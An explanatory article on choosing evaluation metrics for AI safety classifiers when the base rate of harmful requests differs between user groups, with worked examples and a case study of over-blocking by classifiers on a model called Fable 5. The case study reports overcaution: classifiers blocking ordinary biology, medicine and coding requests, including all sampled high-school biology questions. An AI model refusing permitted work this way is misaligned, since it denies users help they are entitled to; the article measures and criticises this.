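# Choosing metrics for safety classifiers when harm prevalence differs between populations

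## How a filter's errors are counted and what the base rate does to them

A safety classifier, or filter, estimates whether a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is harmful enough to block or send for review. People may need to compare two filters, or one filter's record with two groups of users. The share of requests that are truly harmful, called the prevalence or base rate, can differ a hundredfold between groups. Many common scores change with the base rate even when the filter behaves in exactly the same way. Anyone choosing a metric therefore needs to know whether it depends only on the filter or also on the people using it.

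Filters differ in how they classify content and in what happens when they flag it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff collect thousands of examples, label them safe or unsafe under a written policy, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier learns from the labels, without access to the policy. A newer kind of filter, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, is a language model that takes both the policy and the content as input and reasons about how to classify the content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes classifiers that detect restricted biology tasks on the model Claude Fable 5. When one flags a request, the system passes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the user still gets some kind of answer. These differences don't matter for counting errors, because a filter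 can go wrong in the same two ways whether it reroutes requests or refuses them.

Most classifiers produce a score before they make a decision. A filter's threshold is the score above which it acts. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each of 13 categories of harm. In the guide's sample output, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the service flags it only for violence. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that OpenAI keeps its thresholds internal, but developers who receive the raw scores can set their own.

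A filter can also have more than one threshold. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested the filter Jev under two rules. Under the simple rule, it blocked every prompt with a harm probability of 0.5 or more. Under the other, it sent prompts below 0.3 straight to the language model and blocked those at 0.9 or above. For prompts in between, the model wrote an answer, Jev scored that answer, and the user saw it only if the score was below 0.5. Changing the rule changes the errors even when the scores stay the same, so an error rate always describes a filter at particular thresholds.

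### Four outcomes and six rates

Once the filter has decided, each request falls into one of four cells.

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Truly harmful" means harmful under the provider's policy, as a careful reviewer would apply it, so the policy's wording affects which flags count as errors. Anthropic blocks some biology requests that are very likely benign, as a safety margin, and still counts those blocks as false positives. But it treats dual-use research, which could serve a vaccine or a weapon, as material the classifier ought to catch, so rerouting a legitimate virologist's dual-use request counts as a correct flag.

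With N for the total number of requests, the basic rates are:

- Prevalence (base rate), the share of all requests that are truly harmful: (TP + FN) / N
- Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate), the share of harmful requests that the filter flags: TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter flags: FP / (FP + TN)
- Specificity, the share of harmless requests that the filter lets through: TN / (FP + TN), or one minus the false positive rate
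- Precision (positive predictive value), the share of flagged requests that are truly harmful: TP / (TP + FP)
- Flag rate, the share of all requests that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly: (TP + FP) / N

Sensitivity is calculated only from the harmful column of the table, and the false positive rate only from the harmless column, so neither depends on the relative size of the two columns. Precision is calculated from the top row, which includes both columns, so it changes with their relative size. *Taking the Confusion out of the Confusion Matrix* (2016) describes prevalence as a property of the population, not of the classifier. It also shows that three numbers, such as prevalence, sensitivity and specificity, determine all the others.

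The flag rate is the easiest of the six to obtain, because nobody has to establish which requests were really harmful. It is also easy to over-read, because it doesn't show whether the flags were correct. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for the filter system it presents, or 500 requests in a million. If 500 in that million were harmful, the flag rate would be the same whether the system caught all of them or flagged 500 harmless requests and missed every harmful one.

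### Two filters and two groups of users

A running example with invented numbers shows the effect of prevalence. Filter X has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Filter Y flags more requests, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Among general users, 1 request in 2,000 is harmful, compared with 1 in 20 among specialist users, such as people on a security-testing product whose work is close to what the policy forbids.

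The figure of 1 in 2,000 for general users is at least realistic in size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the same share of messages, 0.05%, contains signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Those messages come from people in distress and are not harmful requests, so the match shows only that real filters have to find events this rare.

A million requests from general users contain 500 harmful ones and 999,500 harmless ones. Filter X catches 80% of the harmful requests (400) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (about 1,000). It flags about 1,400 requests in total, 400 of them correctly, so its precision is 29%. A million specialist requests contain 50,000 harmful ones and 950,000 harmless ones. The same filter catches 40,000 of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 950 of the harmless ones, so its precision is 98%.

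| Filter and group | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, general users | 400 | 100 | about 1,000 | 0.14% | 29% |
| X, specialist users | 40,000 | 10,000 | 950 | 4.1% | 98% |
| Y, general users | 475 | 25 | 9,995 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Y, specialist users | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 5.7% | 83% |

The number of false alarms hardly moves between the groups, because harmless requests are the great majority in both. What changes is the number of harmful requests available to catch, which is a hundred times larger among specialists. All the movement in precision comes from there. (The F1 score, which averages precision with sensitivity, moves for the same reason.)

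Filter Y's false positive rate of 1% is easily misread as the share of its flags that are wrong, which is more than 95% among general users. Comparing precisions across groups can also mislead. Filter X is more precise than filter Y on each group, but Y would look much more precise if one team reported Y's 83% precision on specialist traffic and another reported X's 29% on general traffic.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

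The counts follow from Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Here the evidence is a flag. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the rule gives two equations:

P(harmful | flag) = P(flag | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(flag)

P(harmless | flag) = P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless) / P(flag)

Divide the top equation by the bottom one and P(flag) cancels. The left side becomes the odds of harm after a flag, meaning the number of harmful requests for every harmless one among those flagged. On the right, P(harmful) / P(harmless) is the odds of harm before the flag, and P(flag | harmful) / P(flag | harmless) is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. So:

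odds of harm after a flag = odds of harm before it × (sensitivity / false positive rate)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more common a flag is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. For filter X it is 0.80 / 0.001 = 800, and for filter Y it is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95.

For general users, the odds before any flag are 500 to 999,500, or 1 to 1,999. A flag from X multiplies them by 800, giving 800 to 1,999, which is a probability of 800 / 2,799, or 29%. For specialists, the odds start at 1 to 19, and a flag from X raises them to 800 to 19, or 98%. A flag from Y multiplies the odds by 95, giving 95 to 1,999 (4.5%) for general users and 95 to 19, or 5 to 1 (83%), for specialists. Each filter's likelihood ratio is the same for both populations, so the probabilities differ only because the populations have different starting odds.

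The odds form also shows that for half of a filter's flags to be right, its likelihood ratio must equal the odds against harm, which are 19 for specialists and 1,999 for general users. Filter X's ratio of 800 is far more than it needs for specialists but too low for general users. To reach 1,999 with the same sensitivity, X would need a false positive rate of 0.04%, less than half its current rate.

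*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) illustrates the same point with a hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions. The defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of benign interactions, which is its false positive rate. At a base rate of 1%, it stops 900 attacks and interferes with 990 benign interactions, for a precision of 47.6%. If the base rate falls tenfold to 0.1%, the false positive rate must also fall tenfold, to 0.1%, to keep precision about the same (47.4%).

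Within a single population, though, the filter with the higher likelihood ratio (detection rate divided by false positive rate) is more precise, whatever the prevalence. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check citations, this ratio determines the order of the tools, and prevalence determines whether any of them is precise enough to use. With 2% of entries bad, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 flags were false alarms. Some more aggressive models caught at least 89% of the bad entries, but their precision was below 3%.

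The same form of rule applies to requests that the filter lets through, but the multiplier is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. For X that is about 0.2, so a pass cuts the odds of harm to about a fifth. Roughly 1 passed request in 10,000 is harmful among general users, compared with about 1 in 96 among specialists. The higher base rate among specialists makes X's flags more reliable but its passes less reliable.

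### From the clinic to the general public

Medical researchers met this problem first because medical tests are routinely moved from one population to another. People in a clinic have symptoms or a referral, and many of them are ill. When the same test is offered to the general public, where few people are ill, most positive results will be false alarms even if nothing is wrong with the test. This reasoning was familiar in medicine by the late 1970s. Cooper, Saracci and Cole (1979) brought it from the medical literature to laboratory scientists in *Describing the validity of carcinogen screening tests*, and warned that predictive value is a poor index of a screening test's usefulness.

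Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, used a study of liver scans in which three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver. An abnormal scan was correct 88% of the time, but it would be correct only 45% of the time if a quarter of patients had the condition. The fall is much steeper for rarer conditions. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, took the published error rates of an AI system that predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from a normal-looking heart trace. In the original study population, where 8.4% had the condition, 26% of positive results were correct. Among 50-year-olds in general, where the prevalence is about 0.5%, only 1.9% would be correct. Of 1,000 such people tested, 5 have the condition, and the system flags 4 of them along with 204 healthy people.

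The prevalence of harmful prompts in a safety filter's test set can be closer to the clinic's than to the general public's. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* used 970 prompts, of which 720 came from sets of harmful prompts, a prevalence of 74%. At that prevalence, the invented filter Y would have a precision of 99.6%. Its precision among general users is 4.5%, so quoting the test-set figure for them would overstate it by a factor of more than twenty.

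A common remedy in medicine is a second test. *Type 1 diabetes risk factors, risk prediction and presymptomatic detection* argues for several tests because, at a prevalence of 3 in 1,000, a single test gives more false positives than true ones. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI similarly uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. The odds rule explains why this works. Of the general users' requests that filter Y flags, 4.5% are harmful, nearly the prevalence among specialists. If filter X then screened those requests, its precision would be about 97%, provided its errors were independent of Y's. That is optimistic, because a harmless request that one filter flags (a novelist's question about poisons, for example) is likely to be flagged by another.

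All these calculations assume that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same from one group to the next. The running example is constructed that way, but the assumption is doubtful in practice. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) argue in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that the conditions under which a test's error rates are independent of prevalence rarely hold. The assumption is still useful for now because it isolates the effect of prevalence on a score.

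## Stating what is being compared before choosing a score

A filter can be the better choice for one group and the worse choice for another, even if its error rates are the same for both. In a million requests from general users, filter Y catches 75 more harmful requests than filter X and wrongly flags about 9,000 more harmless ones, or about 120 extra false alarms for every extra catch. In a million requests from specialists, Y catches 7,500 more and wrongly flags 8,550 more, or about 1.1 extra false alarms for every extra catch. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose X for general users and Y for specialists.

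We can't say which filter is better until someone names the group. People also use the same data to answer other questions, and it is easy to mistake the answer to one question for the answer to another.

| Question | Scores that answer it | Do they change with prevalence? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two filters is better for this group? | Harmful requests caught and harmless ones wrongly flagged, weighed by cost | Yes, so compare the filters on the same traffic |
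| Does one filter treat two groups equally well? | Sensitivity and false positive rate, separately for each group | Not by themselves |
| What will users in each group experience? | Flags per session or per user, and the share of harmless users with at least one flag | The total number of flags does; wrong flags per harmless request do not |
| How far can a reviewer trust a flag? | Precision or, for a score, calibration (whether 80% of requests scored 0.8 are harmful) | Precision does, and calibration can |

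The answers can conflict. By construction, filter X has the same error rates for general and specialist users, so it treats both groups equally well. Its flag rate is about thirty times higher among specialists, but that doesn't prove bias, because nearly all the extra flags are correct. Its 98% precision on specialist traffic doesn't prove that it works better there, either.

### Quotas and thresholds

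Which filter is better also depends on what happens to the flags. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) sort decisions by whether each is made independently or all share a fixed quota of K cases, and by whether the threshold is already known when someone chooses the classifier.

| | Independent decisions | Fixed quota of K cases |
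|---|---|---|
| Threshold known | Net benefit, accuracy | Precision and recall among the K highest scores |
| Threshold uncertain | Brier score, log loss | AUC-ROC, AUC-PR |

Net benefit counts true positives and subtracts false positives, weighted by how serious they are. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Log loss is similar but penalises confident mistakes more. AUC-ROC is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, and AUC-PR summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity.

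A safety filter's decisions can be independent or compete for a fixed quota. When a filter blocks requests automatically, blocking one doesn't limit how many others it can block, so the decisions are independent. A team with time to read only 500 conversations has a quota and needs the harmful ones at the top of its queue. If the team can review 500 requests per million from each group, even a perfect ranking would find only 1% of the specialists' 50,000 harmful requests, but all 500 from general users. Recall within a quota therefore also changes with prevalence.

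When the threshold is uncertain, changing the range of thresholds a score averages over can reverse a ranking. Flores and colleagues show this with models that predict breast cancer. Doctors may recommend the drug tamoxifen to a woman whose estimated risk passes a threshold, but guidelines put that threshold anywhere from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had the worst log loss of the four tested when the loss was averaged over all possible thresholds (0.193, against about 0.156 for the others; lower is better). The same model had the best log loss when the average covered only thresholds from 1.66% to 3% (0.0123, against 0.0153).

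Their main complaint is about accuracy. If each false positive costs c and each miss costs 1 − c, the expected cost per request is:

c × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity)

When c is one half, this is half the overall error rate, so choosing the most accurate filter means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. That is seldom reasonable when harm is rare. Among general users, filter X is 99.89% accurate and filter Y is 99.00% accurate, but a filter that never flags anything is 99.95% accurate.

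Accuracy is still popular. Flores and colleagues used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and list the scores reported in those that tested binary classifiers. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC-ROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Brier scores and log loss were rare at all three, although Flores and colleagues believe that most real uses involve independent decisions and an uncertain threshold.

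The evidence that accuracy is popular is better than the evidence for that mismatch. The researchers confirmed the main counts with a stronger model and found them reliable when they checked a handful of papers by hand. The stronger model also classified nearly all the decisions as independent, but the researchers left this out of their summary because that classification required more complex reasoning.

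Their framework also assumes that prevalence stays the same between training and use. It can help someone choose a score for one population, but it doesn't establish whether that score can be compared between two populations.

### Groups, harm and the unit of counting

Even the right score means little until the people comparing filters have decided what they are counting, starting with how to define the groups. The specialists in the running example are the users of one product, but a provider could instead define them by profession, by the subject of their requests or by whether it has verified who they are. Each definition would give a different prevalence. If the definition is by subject, one person can belong to several groups. If it depends on the filter's own output ("users with at least one flag"), the comparison becomes circular. Settling the definition before looking at the results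 is also safer, because with enough ways to divide users, somebody can usually find one that favours their filter.

Harm needs a definition as well, and the subject of a request is a poor guide to it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw)
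- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems
- benign uses, such as debugging

Anthropic intends to block the first two categories on Fable 5, and in practice it also blocks a large fraction of low-risk dual use as a safety margin. It says that legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk category differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which the text of a request often doesn't show. A labeller who applies the policy to the text and a labeller who knows the sender could therefore get different error rates for the same filter.

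That leaves the unit, which can be a message, a session or a user. Small error rates per message add up over many messages. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, the chance that someone who sends n harmless requests gets at least one wrong flag is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Filter Y has a false positive rate of 1%, so a user who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. At filter X's rate of 0.1%, that chance is 9.5%, but it rises to 63% for a user who sends 1,000 harmless requests.

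Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because people return to the same subjects. Suppose that Y wrongly flags 10% of the harmless requests from one user in ten, and none from anyone else. Its overall false positive rate is still 1%, and the average is still one wrong flag per 100 requests, but all the wrong flags now fall on 10% of users, who get about ten each per 100 requests. Those users face a serious obstacle, whereas independent errors would be a small nuisance for most people.

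The design of a filter can add to the clustering. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. Returning to Fable 5 after a block may trigger another, because the original request is still part of the conversation. This would count as two errors if we count by message but only one if we count by session.

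Prevalence also depends on whether the unit is a request or a user. Suppose each general user sends 100 requests, and 1 in 2,000 requests is harmful. If the harmful requests are scattered at random, 4.9% of users send at least one. If they all come from users who send 50 harmful requests each, only 0.1% of users do.

Misses accumulate in the same way as false alarms. If filter X's errors are independent, someone who makes five harmful requests has a 67% chance of getting at least one past it and a more than 99.9% chance of having at least one flagged. A provider that suspends accounts after one flag could count that user as caught, while a provider that only blocks individual requests would usually have let at least one harmful request through.

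### Fable 5's safeguards, June to August 2026

A figure is hard to interpret when the group, the unit or the meaning of harm is unclear, as Anthropic's reports on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 show. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the new classifiers trigger when they detect topics related to these fields, so a flag could mean only that the subject had come up. Yet the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

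The two facts are compatible if few sessions involve biology. Suppose 4% do, and the classifiers flag all of them along with 0.5% of other sessions. The overall flag rate is then about 4.5%, which is far below the rate for biology sessions and far above the rate for the rest.

The 5% figure is also hard to compare with figures in other units. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that a separate safeguard, on the development of advanced AI models, would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. If traffic means requests, part of the gap comes from the difference in units. If each session has 20 requests and each request is flagged independently, a flag rate of 0.26% per request would affect about 5% of sessions.

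The launch figure also may not have held all summer. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The effect of a flag also varied between users. In Anthropic's apps, another model answered and, by default, handled the rest of the conversation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who used Fable 5 through the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* (2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests. Measuring what users experience requires counting these interruptions as well as the flags.

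In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. In the company's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Each fallback is a flag, whether right or wrong, so the 85% is a drop in total flags rather than a measured false positive rate.

Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 biology requests, of which 900 were harmless and 100 were within the policy's scope. The new one flags 150. If those include all 100 in-scope requests, wrong flags have fallen from 900 to 50 and the classifier misses nothing it used to catch. If instead both kinds of flag fell by 85%, the new classifier catches only 15 of the 100. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, which makes the first case more likely than the second. But it published neither a miss rate nor a false positive rate, and calculating the false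 positive rate would require a count of the harmless biology requests that got through.

Anthropic's later *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the improvement differently, applying the 85% to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This would be a fall in the false positive rate for one kind of request, but the starting rate is still missing. An 85% cut would leave a rate of 15% if the old classifier flagged every such request, and 1.5% if it flagged one in ten.

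The same announcement reports a 60% reduction for the cybersecurity safeguards, first in false positives and later in interventions per session. Part of that reduction came from a change in policy, because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Flags on that work would disappear even if the classifier were no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, measured a false positive rate on 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

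| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security | 0 of 60 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% depends on the choice of subjects, and few people divide their questions equally among these eight. Fifteen questions per subject is also too few to give precise rates. Still, the contrast between biology and mathematics is far too large to be due to chance, and it fits the launch policy of blocking most biology.

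Whether such blocks are errors depends on the definition of harm. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that definition would exclude many of the blocks at launch, when the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic still called the blocks on legitimate biology questions false positives, and said it had accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

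Under the policy, blocks on dual-use research in fields such as virology, toxicology and molecular design count as correct, because people who intend harm can present dangerous work as ordinary research. A virologist who means no harm and loses the model's help would still consider the block an error.

A classifier's score can depend heavily on whether "harmful" means that a request falls within the scope of the policy or that its sender intends harm. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 biology requests, of which 10 come from people who intend harm, 790 are legitimate dual-use research and 200 are ordinary questions. If the policy covers the first two groups, the classifier's precision is 80% under the first definition and 1% under the second.

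So Anthropic's figures don't necessarily contradict researchers' complaints. The company lists biology among the categories with its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, though it doesn't give the rates. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from researchers over the rerouting at launch, and a low false positive rate under the policy wouldn't resolve their complaint if most of their work is dual-use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that many flagged biology queries to this newer model still go to less capable models, although research teams can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme.

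## Why F1 scores from different groups cannot be compared

Settling the group, the unit and the meaning of harm still leaves the choice of a score, and papers on safety filters often choose F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with a precision of 10% and a sensitivity of 90% has an F1 of 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.50. In terms of the four outcomes:

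F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives don't appear in this formula, so the number of harmless requests may seem not to matter. It matters because false positives come from harmless requests. Write π for prevalence, TPR for sensitivity and FPR for the false positive rate. In N requests, TP = Nπ × TPR, FN = Nπ × (1 − TPR) and FP = N(1 − π) × FPR. Putting these into the formula and dividing the top and bottom by Nπ gives:

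F1 = 2 × TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR × (1 − π)/π)

The fraction (1 − π)/π is the odds against harm, which are 1,999 for general users, 19 for specialists and 1 for a benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful. Filter X's F1 among general users is therefore (2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.001 × 1,999), or 0.42.

| Population | Prevalence | F1 of filter X | F1 of filter Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users | 0.05% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
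| Specialist users | 5% | 0.880 | 0.888 |
| Half-harmful benchmark | 50% | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Each filter has the same error rates in every row, but X's F1 is nearly five times Y's among general users, almost equal to it among specialists, and clearly lower on the benchmark. The ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 4.5%. A developer who picks Y for its benchmark score and deploys it to general users gets the filter with the lower F1 for that group.

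Comparing one filter's F1 between groups is also misleading. A reader who compares Filter X's scores of 0.42 and 0.88 could wrongly conclude that it works twice as well for specialists.

### The score for flagging everything

A filter that flags every request has a sensitivity and a false positive rate of 1. Its F1 is 2 / (2 + (1 − π)/π), which simplifies to:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

A filter that flags every request doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so its F1 score is a useful baseline, but that baseline rises with prevalence. It is 0.001 for general users, 0.095 for specialists, 0.67 for a benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful, and 0.85 for a test set like the one for the filter Jev, where 74% are harmful. Filter Y's F1 among general users (0.087) is lower than the F1 from flagging every specialist request (0.095).

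Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found real models that scored below this baseline on R-Judge, a benchmark in which language models read records of AI agents' actions and judge whether each is unsafe. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 score of 0.690. They tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and 21 gave enough valid answers. Five of these scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell unsafe records from safe ones to some degree.

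Two models just above the baseline have almost the same F1 score but very different false alarm rates. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records, the highest share of any model, and scored 0.702. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B passed only 4% of them, but its published rates imply that it also flagged nearly all the unsafe records, which gives an F1 of about 0.70.

Flagging every record can be defensible when half of them are unsafe. o3-mini caught about 55% of the unsafe records, so labelling every record unsafe instead would catch about 135 more and wrongly flag about 262 more. That is about two extra false alarms per extra catch, which someone worried about misses might accept. With the same error rates but the prevalence found among general users, there would be about 4,300 extra false alarms per extra catch. Wang and colleagues advise publishing all four outcomes (true and false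 positives, true and false negatives) and not relying on F1 alone where true negatives matter.

### Four hypothetical cancer tests

F1 can also rank the wrong test first within a single population, because the formula doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently with their clinical utility*, show this with four invented tests for a cancer that can become incurable if doctors miss it. A positive result leads to a biopsy, which is invasive but far less harmful than a missed cancer. They assume most doctors would start doing biopsies at a cancer risk between 5% and 10%, which means accepting 10 to 20 biopsies to find one cancer.

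The table gives F1 at three prevalences. The numbers of biopsies and missed cancers are for 10,000 patients, 2,000 of whom have cancer (a prevalence of 20%).

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Biopsies | Cancers missed | F1 at 20% | F1 at 12.5% | F1 at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 2,000 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 5,000 | 200 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
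| Highly Sensitive | 95% | 50% | 5,900 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Extremely Sensitive | 99% | 47% | 6,220 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The Specific test has the highest F1 at every prevalence, yet it misses 40% of cancers, the most of the four.

The correct ranking depends on how many extra biopsies each more sensitive test requires for every extra cancer it finds. At 20% prevalence, moving from the Specific to the Sensitive test means 3,000 more biopsies and 600 more cancers found, or 5 biopsies per extra cancer. Moving next to the Highly Sensitive test requires 9 biopsies per extra cancer, and moving from there to the Extremely Sensitive test requires 4. All three numbers are below 10, so even a doctor who would accept only 10 biopsies per cancer should rank the Extremely Sensitive test first and the Specific test last.

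The best test depends on prevalence. At 12.5% prevalence, moving from the Sensitive to the Extremely Sensitive test adds 11 biopsies for each extra cancer found. That is too many for a doctor whose limit is 10, but not for one whose limit is 20.

| Prevalence | Highest F1 | Best test at a limit of 10 biopsies per cancer | Best test at a limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Specific | Extremely Sensitive | Extremely Sensitive |
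| 12.5% | Specific | Sensitive | Extremely Sensitive |
| 9% | Specific | Specific | Extremely Sensitive |

The test with the highest F1 score is the best test in only one of the six cases. Assel and Vickers identified the best tests using net benefit, the cost-weighted score.

A little algebra shows why F1 goes wrong. TP + FP is the number of flags and TP + FN is the number of harmful cases, so F1 equals 2TP / (flags + harmful cases). Suppose a second filter catches more than the first on the same data and also flags more. The second filter has the higher F1 only if its extra flags per extra catch number fewer than:

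2 / (F1 of the first filter)

At 20% prevalence the Specific test has an F1 of 0.60, so a test that finds more cancers gets a higher F1 only if it needs fewer than 3.3 biopsies per extra cancer. The Sensitive test needs 5, so its F1 is lower, although the doctors would accept at least 10. The doctors base their limit on how bad a missed cancer is, while the F1 limit depends on the Specific test's score.

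Assel and Vickers were looking for cases where F1 fails, so their example can't show how often it does. The limit helps show when to expect failures. For a filter with an F1 of 0.8, the limit is 2.5 extra flags per extra catch, so F1 will undervalue more sensitive filters wherever a catch is worth more flags than that. In the running example, someone who would accept ten extra false alarms for each extra catch should switch from filter X to filter Y once prevalence passes 0.6%, but Y's F1 doesn't overtake X's until prevalence reaches 4.5%.

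The same problem arises when people use F1 to set a threshold. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, simulated a classifier at 10% prevalence, counted each miss as 20 false alarms and compared five rules for choosing the threshold. The rule that maximised F1 had the highest F1 on the test data (0.74) but also the highest error total, equivalent to 474 false alarms per 1,000 cases. The total was 274 for a rule that aimed to catch at least 95% of positive cases.

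### Giving recall more weight

F1 belongs to a family of scores, Fβ, in which a β above 1 gives more weight to recall:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

Researchers seldom use this option. Assel and Vickers searched the medical database PubMed and found 13,531 records for "F1 score" and 88 for "F2 score".

In their example, no single β gives the right answer in every case. At 20% prevalence, F2 is highest for the Extremely Sensitive test, but it wrongly ranks the Sensitive test above the Highly Sensitive one. Correcting that order requires a β above about 2.4. F3 ranks all four tests correctly at 20%. At 12.5%, however, F3 is still highest for the Extremely Sensitive test, which is the wrong choice for a doctor whose limit is 10 biopsies per cancer. At 9%, it is highest for the Sensitive test, which is the wrong choice for a doctor whose limit is 20.

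For Fβ, the limit on extra flags per extra catch becomes (1 + β²) / Fβ. This limit still depends on the score, which depends on prevalence, so a β that matches how someone weighs missed harm against false alarms in one population generally won't in another. In the running example, filter Y overtakes filter X at a β of about 0.95 among specialists and 9.7 among general users.

F scores also can't show when a filter isn't worth running. Without a filter, nothing is flagged, so precision is 0/0 and the count formula gives an F1 of 0. Any filter that catches at least one harmful request therefore scores higher than no filter. Among general users, filter Y raises 21 false alarms for each harmful request it catches, so someone willing to accept at most ten per catch would be better off with no filter.

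### Accuracy, Matthews correlation and precision-recall curves

Other common scores change with prevalence to different degrees. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between a filter's flags and the true labels. It is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for random guessing, and it uses all four outcomes. With q for the flag rate, Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive a formula equivalent to:

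MCC = (TPR − FPR) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

The first factor depends only on the filter's error rates, but the square root also depends on prevalence. Accuracy always lies between sensitivity and specificity because it is their average, weighted by the shares of harmful and harmless requests.

| Score | X, general | Y, general | X, specialist | Y, specialist | X, half-harmful | Y, half-harmful |
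|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MCC | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.879 | 0.884 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% | 90% | 97% |

X beats Y on all three scores among general users, and Y beats X on all three on the benchmark. Among specialists, X has slightly higher accuracy, but Y is slightly higher on the other two scores.

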